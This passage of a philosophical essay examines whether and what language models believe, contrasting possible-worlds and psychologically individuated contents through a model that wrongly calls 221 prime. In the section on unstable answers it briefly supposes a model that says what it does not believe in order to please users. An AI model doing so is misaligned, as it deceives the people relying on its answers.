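# Attributing beliefs to language models: possible-worlds contents and psychologically individuated contents

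## What it means to say that a language model believes something

People who build, study and use large language models often say that the models believe things. A user might say that ChatGPT "thinks" the meeting is on Tuesday, or that a coding assistant "believes" a file is in another folder. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. They have also disagreed, since long before language models existed, about what the content of a belief is and when two beliefs are the same.

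An invented example illustrates both disagreements. Someone asks a model to multiply 13 by 17, and it correctly answers 221. In another conversation, someone asks the same model whether 221 is prime, and it says yes. A number with the factors 13 and 17 is not prime, so the second answer is wrong and contradicts the first. What does the model believe about 221? A strong current model would seldom make this mistake with so small a number, but the example works equally well with a larger product of two primes, and such inconsistency is familiar. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, mention models that solve advanced mathematical problems but still fail on variations of the old trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers.

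### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers. The *weights* are the numbers that determine how the calculation goes. Training adjusts them over a huge number of examples until the network predicts text well, and in ordinary use they then stay the same for all users. The *activations* are the intermediate results the network computes while processing a particular text, so they differ from text to text.

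The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *prompt* is the text that someone gives the model to respond to. The *context window* is all the text that the network can take into account at one time, including the prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and whatever the model has produced so far. From this text the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This process is called *sampling*, and it makes the answer depend partly on chance. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 as the first token after the question whether 221 is prime, about one answer in ten will begin with "yes", even though the network computes the same probabilities for that token each time.

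Many recent models also write out steps of reasoning before they answer. The steps become part of the context window, so a model that has written "221 = 13 × 17" computes its verdict from text that includes that line. Millière and Buckner explain that this lets models solve problems with many dependent steps that a single pass through the network cannot solve. They also warn that in some experiments the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. So a line of written reasoning is evidence about what a model believes, but it could be misleading.

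In the two conversations about 221 the weights are identical. The context windows differ, and with them the activations.

### Beliefs and what they are beliefs in

A belief is an attitude towards something that can be true or false. The *content* of a belief is what is believed, such as that it is hot outside, and the *state* of believing it is a condition of the believer. Two people who both believe it is hot outside are in separate states with the same content. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* why attitude and content both matter when the believer is a machine. A system that believes a war has broken out may represent the same content as a system whose goal is for a war to break out, and we would want to tell the two apart.

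A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks rain one-quarter likely. A model's credences can't be read directly off its token probabilities. If a model gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.1 when asked whether 221 is prime, that is not a credence of 0.1 that 221 is prime, because the model might have put the same claim in many other ways. Keeling and Street, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, regard this gap between tokens and contents as intractable.

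Beliefs also persist when nobody is thinking about them. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, and they call a judgement made at a given moment occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a network's dispositional attitudes would be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. On that view, the model in the example may make two conflicting judgements about 221 based on the same set of dispositional beliefs.

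A *possible world* is a complete way things could have been. In some possible worlds it is raining in Paris now, and in others it is dry. There is no possible world in which 221 is prime, because arithmetic does not depend on how things turn out.

We can use these terms to split the puzzle about 221 into two questions. The first is what makes a system a believer, and what makes it believe one thing rather than another. The second is what individuates contents, such as whether the content that 13 × 17 = 221 is the same as the content that 221 is not prime. Within the theory of mental content, Chalmers similarly distinguishes "metasemantics", which gives the conditions for a state to have its content, from "semantics", which describes what the contents are. Most writing on belief in language models is about the first question.

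### What makes a system a believer

*Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple the argument that models obviously have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. A thing can carry information without believing anything. A printed table of factors, for example, carries the information that 221 is 13 times 17. The paper adds that a belief is correct only if it is true, a standard that other representational states need not share. A person can suppose for the sake of argument that 221 is prime without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake.

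According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs that best make sense of its behaviour. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A hypothesis explains behaviour well to the extent that its predictions are accurate, that it is powerful (it yields predictions in many circumstances that can be specified independently), and that it is tractable (the predictions are easy to work out). Someone could explain an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground, but there is no independent way of telling when an apple wants to fall, so the explanation has almost no power. By contrast, if we suppose that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy a cup, that she will stop after several, and that she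 may want another tomorrow. Nobody could work out those predictions from atomic physics in time to use them.

The competing explanation of a language model's behavior is that it predicts the next word. Lederman and Mahowald say this may be accurate, but it is hard to use it to predict how the model will handle a word problem or a social situation, whereas the hypothesis that the model has beliefs and desires gives usable predictions. An interpretationist can therefore hold that models have beliefs without finding a neuron that corresponds to any of them. An occasional contradiction does not refute the attribution either. Biology explains people's shivers and slips of the tongue better than beliefs do, and training may likewise better explain a model's inconsistent answers. On this view, "221 is prime" could be a slip, provided that slips are rare enough.

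In the version of Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) definition quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior* turns this definition into a test. If a model acts as if it had a belief, a single hidden number, the value of that belief, should be enough to reconstruct its answers to the individual questions reasonably accurately. If its behaviour is incoherent, no single number will be enough.

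One number should surely predict the answers to both "Is 221 prime?" and "Is 221 a prime number?", but it is harder to say whether it should also predict the answer to "What is 13 × 17?" If the content that 13 × 17 = 221 is the same as the content that 221 is not prime, one number should govern the answers to both questions, and in the example it cannot. If they are two contents, there are two numbers to estimate, and the model has failed to connect the contents. Interpretationists pick the beliefs that best predict the behaviour, so someone must first say what the candidate beliefs are and when two of them count as one. This requirement is an inference from the definition, not a part of it, but an older text suggests the same. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis set out the task of working out a person's beliefs from the physical facts about him. Chalmers quotes the format that Lewis proposed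 for the results, in which Karl believes, to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a certain sentence expresses. Even with every blank filled in, that format does not specify what a proposition is.

Representationalism, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, holds that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing and plays the right causal role in the system. Behaviour that can be well explained by attributing a belief is not enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations as if a square had changed colour,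 the model's next moves changed to match. So the states carried information about the board, and the model used it. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether states of this kind in language models amount to beliefs, since beliefs must also work together with desires to guide action.

A representationalist looking into the 221 case would search the activations in both conversations. Suppose the search succeeds, and one state turns out to handle the multiplication and a quite separate one the question about primes. That would be two states. It would not yet be two contents, any more than "9" and "IX" are two numbers. Some representationalist theories even push towards counting few contents. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, whose definition Goldstein and Levinstein report, a state carries the information that *p* if and only if, given suitable background conditions, the probability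 of *p* given the state is 1:

P(*p* | state) = 1.

A truth of arithmetic has probability 1 given anything. So if a state carries the information that p whenever p has probability 1 given that state, then every state of every system, including a thermometer's reading, carries the information that 13 × 17 = 221. Other theories determine what a state represents by the inferences that lead to and from it, so they can easily distinguish the multiplication from the claim about primes. A representationalist could accept either kind of theory.

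Both views have trouble with models that change their answers, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They sketch two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one agent believes that 13 × 17 = 221, another believes that 221 is prime, and neither contradicts itself. (Whether the believer is the model, an instance of it or a character it plays is a separate, large question.) Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe. Either reply might be right about a given case. But the first does not explain why both answers would appear in one conversation, and the second is hard to apply here because there is no obvious reason why a wrong answer about 221 would please anyone. One believer may still sincerely hold both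 beliefs, in which case we have to ask what their contents are.

### Doubts about the word "belief"

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warned that words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" are philosophically loaded, and that using them of language models encourages people to see these systems as more human than they are. He explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that his concern is with the use of words. By "LLMs do not literally have beliefs", he meant only that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same. He rejected readers' interpretation that a model cannot have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor.

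Shanahan is cautious because the word "belief" comes from how people make sense of creatures that find things out and then act differently. A simple chatbot asked whether a nearby pot is full of water cannot walk over and look. A bare network, which only maps a text to probabilities for the next token, does not even behave, and Shanahan finds talk of its beliefs misleading. Less caution is needed as engineers add a program that lets the network converse, then image input, then tools such as web pages or Python code, and finally a real or virtual body.

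The objection is fair, and it counts against carelessly inferring that a model believes something because it said so. It applies less to the 221 example than to the pot example, because checking whether 221 is prime takes some division but no physical movement, and a system that can run Python code can do the division and correct itself. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which defends talk of minds in language models against attempts to debunk it, argues that attributing consciousness to a model calls for greater caution than attributing beliefs and desires.

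One can also set the dispute aside, as Chalmers does in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by introducing the term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted, on a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes that *p*. The definition follows interpretationism, but Chalmers is stipulating what a new term means rather than proposing a theory of belief. Saying that a model quasi-believes something therefore leaves open whether it believes it. He expects the objection that models are too erratic to interpret in this way, and replies that a consistent core is enough. He grants that a model may be too inconsistent in some areas to have quasi-beliefs there. Prime numbers might be such an area for the model in the example.

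The prefix "quasi-" doesn't change the content of the belief being attributed. Someone who says that a model quasi-believes that 221 is prime has to explain that content just as someone who says "believes" does. A reader who doubts that models believe anything can therefore add the prefix throughout without affecting the arguments about content. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees, in a sense of "represent" that requires no mind. It is unclear whether the thermostat also represents the temperature in Celsius, because the two descriptions are true in exactly the same circumstances and nothing in the device seems to favour one over the other. But a person can be sure that it is 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside and have no idea what that is in Celsius.

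There are two main views of what the content of a belief is. On the first, a content is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so contents true in exactly the same worlds are the same content. This implies that every believer believes all the truths of logic and mathematics (*logical omniscience*). On the second, contents are psychologically individuated, which means that the identity of a content depends on how the thinker represents the matter (its *mode of presentation*) and on what the thinker infers from it. A thinker can then believe one content without believing another that is true in all the same worlds. For example, a model could believe that 13 × 17 = 221 without believing that 221 is not prime. On the first view this is impossible, because the two contents are the same.

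## Belief contents as sets of possible worlds

The view on which "13 × 17 = 221" and "221 is not prime" have the same content rests on two definitions. By the first, a content P is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The second concerns the believer. A *belief state* B is the set of worlds that might, for all the believer believes, be the actual one, and

the subject believes P if and only if B ⊆ P,

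where "B ⊆ P" means that every world in B is also in P. So a person believes that it is raining in Paris if it is raining there in every world she leaves open. If she has no idea about the weather, she leaves open worlds of both kinds, and a look out of the window removes some of them. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, credits this picture of knowledge as a narrowing of possibilities to the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, calls the rule about B the standard model of belief and notes that it is in wide use outside philosophy too.

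### An example with four worlds

Suppose a coding assistant faces two open questions: whether a file is in the folder `src` and whether the program's tests pass. A complete possible world settles every question, but if we consider only these two, there are four worlds.

| World | Is the file in `src`? | Do the tests pass? |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |
| w4 | no | no |

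The content that the file is in `src` is {w1, w2}, the content that the tests pass is {w1, w3}, and the content that they fail is {w2, w4}. If the assistant believes that the file is in `src` and has no view about the tests, then B = {w1, w2}. B is not a subset of {w1, w3} or of {w2, w4}, so the assistant believes neither that the tests pass nor that they fail.

A user now tells the assistant that if the file is in `src`, the tests pass. This is false only in w2. The assistant trusts the user and rules out w2, which leaves B = {w1}. It now believes that the tests pass, because {w1} ⊆ {w1, w3}. This description includes no inference step, because the assistant already believes the conclusion once it accepts what the user said.

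13 × 17 is 221 in all four worlds, regardless of where the file is or what the tests do. The content that 13 × 17 = 221 is therefore the set of all four worlds, and the content that 221 is prime is the empty set, ∅.

### What follows from the definitions

Write W for the set of all possible worlds. Five results take a line or two each.

- Belief is closed under entailment. P entails Q if Q is true in every world where P is true, so P ⊆ Q. If B ⊆ P and P ⊆ Q, then B ⊆ Q.
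- Belief is closed under conjunction. The content "P and Q" is the set of worlds that P and Q share. If all of B lies in P and all of B lies in Q, then all of B lies in what they share.
- Every believer believes every necessary truth. A necessary truth is true in all worlds, so its content is W, and B ⊆ W whatever B is.
- Necessarily equivalent beliefs are one belief. If P and Q are true in the same worlds, they are sets with the same members, and sets with the same members are identical.
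- Anyone whose beliefs conflict believes everything. If B lies within P and also within not-P, it lies within ∅, so B is itself empty. The empty set is a subset of every set.

The fourth result follows from the definition of content alone. Someone who rejects the rule about B must still accept, as Soysal points out, that whoever believes one mathematical truth believes them all. Closure under entailment is nearly as hard to avoid. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, derives it without mentioning B. If P entails Q, then P is true in exactly the same worlds as "P and Q", so they are the same content, and anyone who believes P believes "P and Q". Anyone who believes "P and Q" surely believes Q, so anyone who believes P believes Q.

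The same problems arise for degrees of belief. By the laws of probability, if P entails Q, a believer's credence in Q must be at least as high as their credence in P. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, give the example of Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Wiles could presumably be certain of the axioms of arithmetic before he was certain of the theorem, but the laws rule this out if the axioms entail the theorem. The laws also require a credence of 1 in any necessary truth, so a model could not be 90% confident that 221 is not prime.

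In the 221 example, then, the model believes in both conversations that 221 is not prime, even in the one where it answers that 221 is prime. The content of that answer is ∅, and B ⊆ ∅ only if B is empty. If B were empty, the model would believe every claim, including that Paris is in France and that Paris is in Japan. A model that answers ordinary questions about Paris sensibly does not have an empty B, so by these definitions it does not believe that 221 is prime. The claim that 221 is prime also has the same content as the claim that 2 + 2 = 5, though a model might sometimes make the first mistake and never the second.

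An interpretationist should find this awkward. Every believer believes W at all times, so attributing that belief to a model gives no reason to expect one answer about 221 rather than another. The attribution therefore fails Lederman and Mahowald's test of predictive success, though they do not discuss this case.

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Since the hypothesis is true in every world, its content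 is W, the same as the content that 2 + 2 = 4. By the definitions, every child who could add already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and so did Claude before it began, even though a strong model had to work it out.

One response is that the definitions describe an ideal. Jago reports that Hintikka held that if people know some premises, and an argument they would accept leads from those premises to a conclusion, they cannot defensibly keep denying that they know the conclusion. That might be a good account of what a believer is committed to, but Jago objects that some arguments are too long for any physical reasoner to follow. If Hintikka requires only that a proof exist, and not that the person would accept it, the defence merely repeats the logic it was meant to justify. Treating the definitions as an ideal would also leave the wrong answer about 221 unexplained, because the model in that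 conversation is not an ideal reasoner.

### The case for possible-worlds contents

Philosophers who accept these definitions know their consequences. Robert Stalnaker, who has defended possible-worlds contents since the 1970s, thinks they follow from the best explanation of how a physical thing can have beliefs. Stanley's *"Assertion" and Intentionality* sets out the argument. According to the pragmatic half of Stalnaker's theory, a creature that believes P tends to act in ways that would get it what it wants if P and its other beliefs were true. According to the causal half, under good conditions the creature would be in that state only if P were true.

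To start with the pragmatic half, suppose the assistant wants to edit the file and opens `src`. The action succeeds in w1 and w2 and fails in w3 and w4. To explain why the assistant opened `src`, we need to know that it had ruled out the worlds where the file is elsewhere, but not whether it stores the file's location as a sentence, a diagram of folders or a pattern across thousands of numbers. Each of these would lead to the same action, which would succeed in the same worlds. Stalnaker concludes that the form of a representation is not part of its content. A belief explains action by how it divides the possibilities, and a set of worlds captures exactly that division. Two believers can therefore share a belief even if they represent things in radically different ways.

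The causal half supports the same conclusion. A tree's rings indicate its age. If they indicate that the tree is over eighty years old, they can hardly fail to indicate that it is over fifty, because every tree over eighty is over fifty. Bjerring and Tang explain that, similarly, if a state of believing P depends on P's being true in the environment, it also depends on the truth of whatever P entails. A necessary truth is true in every environment, so every such state indicates it. This is why, on Dretske's definition, even a thermometer's reading carries the information that 13 × 17 = 221.

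Soysal reports that Stalnaker has since acknowledged that this theory of belief does not strictly entail that contents are sets of worlds. But if contents are sets of worlds, the theory does entail closure. It also gives Stalnaker a principled reason not to abandon sets of worlds in response to the examples. In a passage that Stanley quotes, he says that if sets of worlds were only a technical device for systematising our intuitions about belief, the examples from mathematics would show that it was the wrong device. Since there is also an argument that the device is right, it is less clear how to respond to them.

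David Lewis arrived at similar contents in a different way. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he held that mental states are whatever states play certain causal roles, such as leading from perception to action. In people, these are brain states. Lewis allowed that there might soon be artificial intelligences in which very different states play the same roles, or nearly the same ones.

Lewis also denied that ordinary talk about belief presupposes sentences in the head. Suppose a piece of paper represents the Melbourne suburb of Collingwood as lying east of Fitzroy. If the paper is a page of writing, you may be able to tear off a scrap with exactly that content, but you can't do this with a map, because any scrap that shows one suburb east of the other also shows something of their shape and size. Beliefs might be like the map. Lewis remarks that a connectionist network, which stores information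 across many connections at once, is even less like a page of writing than a map is. Language models are connectionist networks, and if they represent the world as Lewis thought such networks might, there may be no part of the weights that is the belief about 221 and nothing else.

Lewis inferred that the plural "beliefs" may be bogus, like "the mumps". Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, disagrees, arguing that "beliefs" refers to what someone believes, and that a single map represents many things as being so, however it stores them. Much like the map, the set B is one state, and the beliefs are the many contents that contain it.

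Starting with the whole belief state has a practical attraction. A theory that starts with individual belief reports must say what role in behaviour goes with believing each of the countless sentences that can follow "believes that". Schwarz, in *Epistemic Counterparts 3*, thinks nobody has done this and that the prospects look poor. Saying what role goes with leaving open one range of worlds rather than another seems more feasible, at least in principle, and Schwarz credits Lewis with outlining the steps in 1974. The approach also allows for believers without language. A commenter on another of Schwarz's posts argues that a dog can believe that dinner is on the table even if it has no concept of dinner. Its owner uses the word to pick out the worlds that make sense of what the dog does.

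This account is persuasive for beliefs about files, dinners and suburbs, which rule out some worlds and leave others. But a belief whose content is W, the set of all possible worlds, rules out none, so Stalnaker has to identify something else that the person or model is ignorant of.

### Ignorance of what a sentence says

Stalnaker answers that apparent ignorance of a necessary truth is really ignorance about language. This *metalinguistic* reply works well for names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, so on Stalnaker's view "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is a necessary truth. In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker considers a man called O'Leary who doubts it, and asks what O'Leary thinks the world might be like. A natural answer is that O'Leary leaves open worlds in which one heavenly body appears in the evening, a different one appears in the morning, and people came to call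 the first "Hesperus" and the second "Phosphorus". The sentence would be false in such a world, so O'Leary's doubt does distinguish between possible worlds.

For mathematics the method is the same. The sentence "221 is not prime" expresses a necessary truth, but only because of what its words mean. If English speakers had used "prime" to mean "odd", it would have been false. Soysal writes the content at issue as

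{w : the sentence S expresses W in w},

the set of worlds in which S has a meaning that makes it necessarily true. A believer can fail to believe this, because it is not true in every world. Different sentences give different sets, so there are as many of these contents as there are mathematical sentences. The model could then believe that "13 × 17 = 221" expresses a truth without believing that "221 is not prime" does. And what Claude and Alpöge found out about the Riemann hypothesis was that a certain sentence expresses a truth.

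Stalnaker still holds that everyone believes W. His reply, as Speaks explains it, is that when we say someone believes that arithmetic is incomplete, we are usually reporting a belief about a sentence. That report can be false even though the person believes W.

Schwarz, in *Reasoning II*, asks what the excluded worlds are like. The question has a good answer in O'Leary's case, but a strange one when you calculate that the square root of 1156 is 34. On the metalinguistic account, you have ruled out worlds in which "square root of 1156" and "34" refer to different numbers. In such worlds, "1156" might refer to 1157, or "square root" might mean the square root minus one, but you could surely have ruled those worlds out before you began calculating.

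The account also has trouble with translation. Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, argues that a variant of an objection by the logician Alonzo Church defeats it. In outline, if an English speaker who does a sum learns something about an English sentence, and a French speaker who does the same sum learns something about a French one, they have learnt different things. That seems wrong. A user who asks about 221 first in English and then in French would expect to be asking the same question.

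Soysal, who defends the reply, thinks such complaints look weaker if mathematical truths are true by definition, because mathematicians would then be discovering which sentences follow from the definitions. This account might suit the Riemann hypothesis better than it first appears, since a Lean proof shows that one sentence follows from others, but it leads to a more serious problem.

### The gap among the facts about sentences

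Belief is closed under entailment whatever the beliefs are about, so beliefs about sentences are closed too. Stalnaker credits this objection to Lawrence Powers, Saul Kripke and Hartry Field. A version about understanding is still associated with Field, and Speaks works through it using Fermat's Last Theorem. Applied to 221, that version goes as follows.

1. The model understands the sentence "221 is not prime", so it believes that the sentence means that 221 is not prime.
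2. 221 is not prime in any possible world. So in every world where the sentence means that 221 is not prime, the sentence is true.
3. By closure, the model believes that the sentence is true.

Stalnaker wanted to avoid this conclusion, and his defenders can reject the first step, as Soysal notes. Given possible-worlds contents, to believe that the sentence means that 221 is not prime is to believe that it expresses W, which is the information that the ignorant person lacks. Such a person believes only that the longer sentence, "'221 is not prime' means that 221 is not prime", is true. This defence is consistent, but its drawback is that a competent speaker who hasn't done the arithmetic doesn't know what the sentence means, even though someone who understands a sentence ordinarily knows what it means.

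The other version needs no premise about what the whole sentence means. Bjerring and Tang quote it in Stalnaker's own words, as a problem about the axioms of logic. Suppose the model believes that "13 × 17 = 221" expresses a truth. Suppose it also believes a general fact about how we use words, that whenever a sentence of the form "*a* × *b* = *c*" is true and *a* and *b* are whole numbers greater than 1, the sentence "*c* is not prime" is true. Both beliefs are about language, and either could have been false. Together they entail that "221 is not prime" is true, so by closure the model believes that too. The metalinguistic reply recasts a failure to connect two truths of arithmetic as a failure to connect facts about sentences, but closure rules out both failures.

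The Lean proof illustrates the problem. Lean has a few basic principles and rules, and long proofs apply them repeatedly. Someone might correctly believe that the principles express truths and that the rules lead only from truths to truths. The final line necessarily follows by those rules, so by the definitions everyone already believes that it does. Therefore, before anyone had written the 17 million lines, this person already believed that the sentence stating the Riemann hypothesis was true.

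Stalnaker replies that one believer can have several belief states at once, so the premises may never belong to the same state. Soysal doubts that this covers every case and proposes to limit closure by what a believer can compute. On a first version of this proposal, to know that a sentence expresses a necessary truth, you must have that information in the standard sense and a procedure that reliably gives the verdict "true" within some limit on time, attention and other resources. For belief, the procedure need not be reliable. Someone who can quickly divide by 11, or who has memorised a list, knows that 1,001 is not prime, but someone who would need months to check that 38,629 is prime does not know that it is.

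This fits systems that reason in text fairly well. A model might not know that "221 is not prime" is true if the limit is a single word of output, but might know it if the limit is a page of written steps. Before the proof, Claude had no procedure for the Riemann hypothesis that would finish within a reasonable limit. Still, the first version explains ignorance better than error, because it keeps the rule that a subject believes P only if B ⊆ P. If the model's beliefs about multiplication and the word "prime" already entail that "221 is prime" is false, it cannot also believe that this sentence is true unless B is empty. Yet the model in the example answers without hesitation that 221 is prime.

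### The metalinguistic reply applied to a system that processes text

Stalnaker and his critics were arguing about people, and one objection to the metalinguistic reply does not apply to language models. Schwarz imagines a Martian who has no language but is very good at chess. When the Martian works out his next move, he learns something, but surely nothing about sentences. The commenter who brought up the dog answers that a theorist may describe the Martian's belief state in terms of sentences without attributing any concept of a sentence to him. Schwarz responds that a creature with no opinion about whether sentences exist leaves open worlds that contain none, and so has no beliefs about which sentences are true. If that is right, the metalinguistic reply is unavailable for believers without language, though handling such believers was meant to be one of the strengths of possible-worlds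 contents. A language model doesn't raise this difficulty, because it has learnt almost everything it knows about arithmetic from strings of words and digits.

But a model that processes sentences may still know what they say. Suppose the model that calls 221 prime can define "prime", translate "221 is not prime" into French, and give the factors of 15 and 21. If it did not know what the sentence says, we would expect it to fail at least one of these tasks. It could correct its answer by dividing 221 by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, but a dictionary would not help. By the interpretationist's own standard of prediction, "it hasn't done the division" explains the error better than "it doesn't know what the sentence means".

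A defender might answer that a model can know what each word in a sentence contributes without having put the contributions together, and so not know what the sentence expresses. That is a reasonable description of the case, but closure rules it out. The meanings of the words and the way they combine entail that the sentence expresses W, so a model that knows both must also believe that the sentence expresses W. The reply therefore works only if the model does not really understand the sentence. That may be true of some models and some sentences, but it is not a plausible general account of models' mistakes in arithmetic.

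Field also objects to the idea that explanations of action need only divisions among possibilities, as Bjerring and Tang report in a note. Imagine one person who believes he can divide a 60-degree angle into three equal parts with compass and straightedge, and another who believes that a particular map needs more than four colours. Neither thing is possible, so both beliefs have the content ∅. Yet the first person reaches for a compass and the second for coloured pencils. Field doubts that we could explain the difference by their attitudes to sentences, and does not think that dividing their beliefs into compartments helps much more. Software agents built on language models could differ in the same way. One that took 221 for a prime might use it in an encryption exercise that needs a prime, while one that took 2 + 2 to be 5 would get its invoices wrong. To predict which mistake an agent will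 make, we have to distinguish the two beliefs, and we can't do that by their sets of worlds because both sets are empty.

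## Belief states divided by context

Stalnaker replies to the closure problem by keeping contents as sets of possible worlds but allowing one believer to have several belief states, each of which guides behaviour in different circumstances. Philosophers call this view *fragmentation*. Beliefs are then closed under entailment only within each state. If someone believes P in one state and "if P, then Q" in another, they may never come to believe Q.

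### Several maps instead of one

The best-known case comes from Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but Lewis denied that he had ever held all three together. He used some of them in one kind of situation and others elsewhere, and those he used at any one time were consistent.

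In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines Lewis being asked which way is north. On Nassau Street he points at right angles to the street, but on the train he points along the track. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the track are parallel. No possible world fits all of this, so a single belief state would have to be empty. Two states can fit it, one containing only worlds where both the street and the track run east–west, and the other only worlds where both run north–south. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and Egan follows Seth Yalcin in replacing the map with an atlas.

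Egan thinks it would help very little to posit a single, inconsistent belief state instead. Lewis steers sensibly by one map on the street and by another on the train. He doesn't choose directions at random or read up on strange geometries, as he might if he thought that Princeton had an impossible layout. If Egan is right, even a theory with finer contents than sets of worlds must explain which beliefs guide behavior in which contexts.

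Beliefs can also fail to guide behaviour when they are consistent. Egan describes a friend who, when a power cut turned off the television, went upstairs to check email on a computer instead. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity from the same supply but didn't use that information.

Egan pairs each belief state with the situations and the kinds of behaviour that it guides, because a list of belief states is not enough to predict what anyone will do. Such a list does not distinguish Lewis from a man who uses the north–south map on the street and the east–west map on the train. Kinds of behaviour matter because a person can use two states at once. In an example adapted from Stalnaker, a strong chess player gives his classmates terrible advice about their games while playing his own game very well.

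### Why one credence function is not enough

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea into a theory of rational decision. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) begins with a story in which Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson gives the answer to a hard logic problem by noon. Noon is seconds away, and Watson has never thought about the problem. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach, and surely Watson may look at it.

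Standard decision theory implies that Watson should not look at the note. It represents his credences by a function that obeys the laws of probability, so he already has a credence of 1 in the correct answer. On this view, looking at the note would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

If we dropped the laws of probability and gave each sentence its own credence, Watson could have a low credence in the answer, and he should look. But he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which would be irrational in anyone who understands "and". We want to require some logical competence but not logical omniscience. Let q be a function that gives each sentence a credence, and say that q *respects* the entailment from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B). Elga and Rayo prove that we cannot impose the natural requirement, which is that q must respect every obvious entailment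 but may violate the others.

1. Take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next, while the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ is far from obvious. Long proofs supply such chains.
2. If q respects every step, then q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).
3. It follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), so q also respects the entailment that is not obvious.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in the conjunction of some axioms and 0.5 in a theorem proved from them. Their credence must fall somewhere along the proof, and wherever it falls, they give a claim less credence than something that obviously entails it.

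The proof concerns credences in sentences and assumes nothing about sets of worlds, so making contents finer doesn't avoid its conclusion as long as a believer has one credence function at a time. Elga and Rayo also point out that credences in sentences make a choice depend on how we describe the options. Suppose a pianist could press a key with the ring finger of her left hand, which is the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If her credences are incoherent, the two descriptions could give the same act different expected values. Elga and Rayo don't think these problems are unanswerable, and they mention an alternative that keeps one credence function and restricts how it changes over time, but their own solution is to give a believer several credence functions.

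### Access tables

Two people are trying to complete an English word that has four missing letters followed by "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. One fills in the blanks at once, and the other is stuck, though she would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt". In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) conclude that both people have the information but can access it under different conditions. They compare an ordinary phone book with one sorted by number. The two books contain the same listings, but only the second lets you quickly look up whose number you have.

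An *access table* lists types of condition and pairs each condition c with a probability function P_c over sets of possible worlds. For the person who is stuck, one row covers working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind, and its function gives a high probability to the worlds where "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling. Another row covers working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind, and its function gives those worlds a low probability. The *fragmented choice rule* connects the table to action:

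in condition c, choose the act with the highest expected utility according to P_c.

A believer with only one row would simply follow standard decision theory.

Elga and Rayo say that it is appropriate to ascribe a set of beliefs to a person if the behaviour those beliefs predict is similar enough to the behaviour the whole table predicts. A single row doesn't settle what she believes. The low probability in the second row does not mean that she doubts that "dreamt" is a word. If a high probability in some row were enough for confidence, she would be confident both that it is a word with that spelling and that it isn't.

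Each P_c obeys the laws of probability for sets of worlds. But it need not treat sentences in the way a logician would, because in some worlds people use "and" or "not" with different meanings. This is the metalinguistic reply again. To ensure ordinary competence, Elga and Rayo add a *local coherence condition*. Write P_c[A] for the probability that sentence A is true, and call a sentence *salient* in c if the believer is attending to it there. A basic logical truth must have probability 1, and for any salient sentences A and B,

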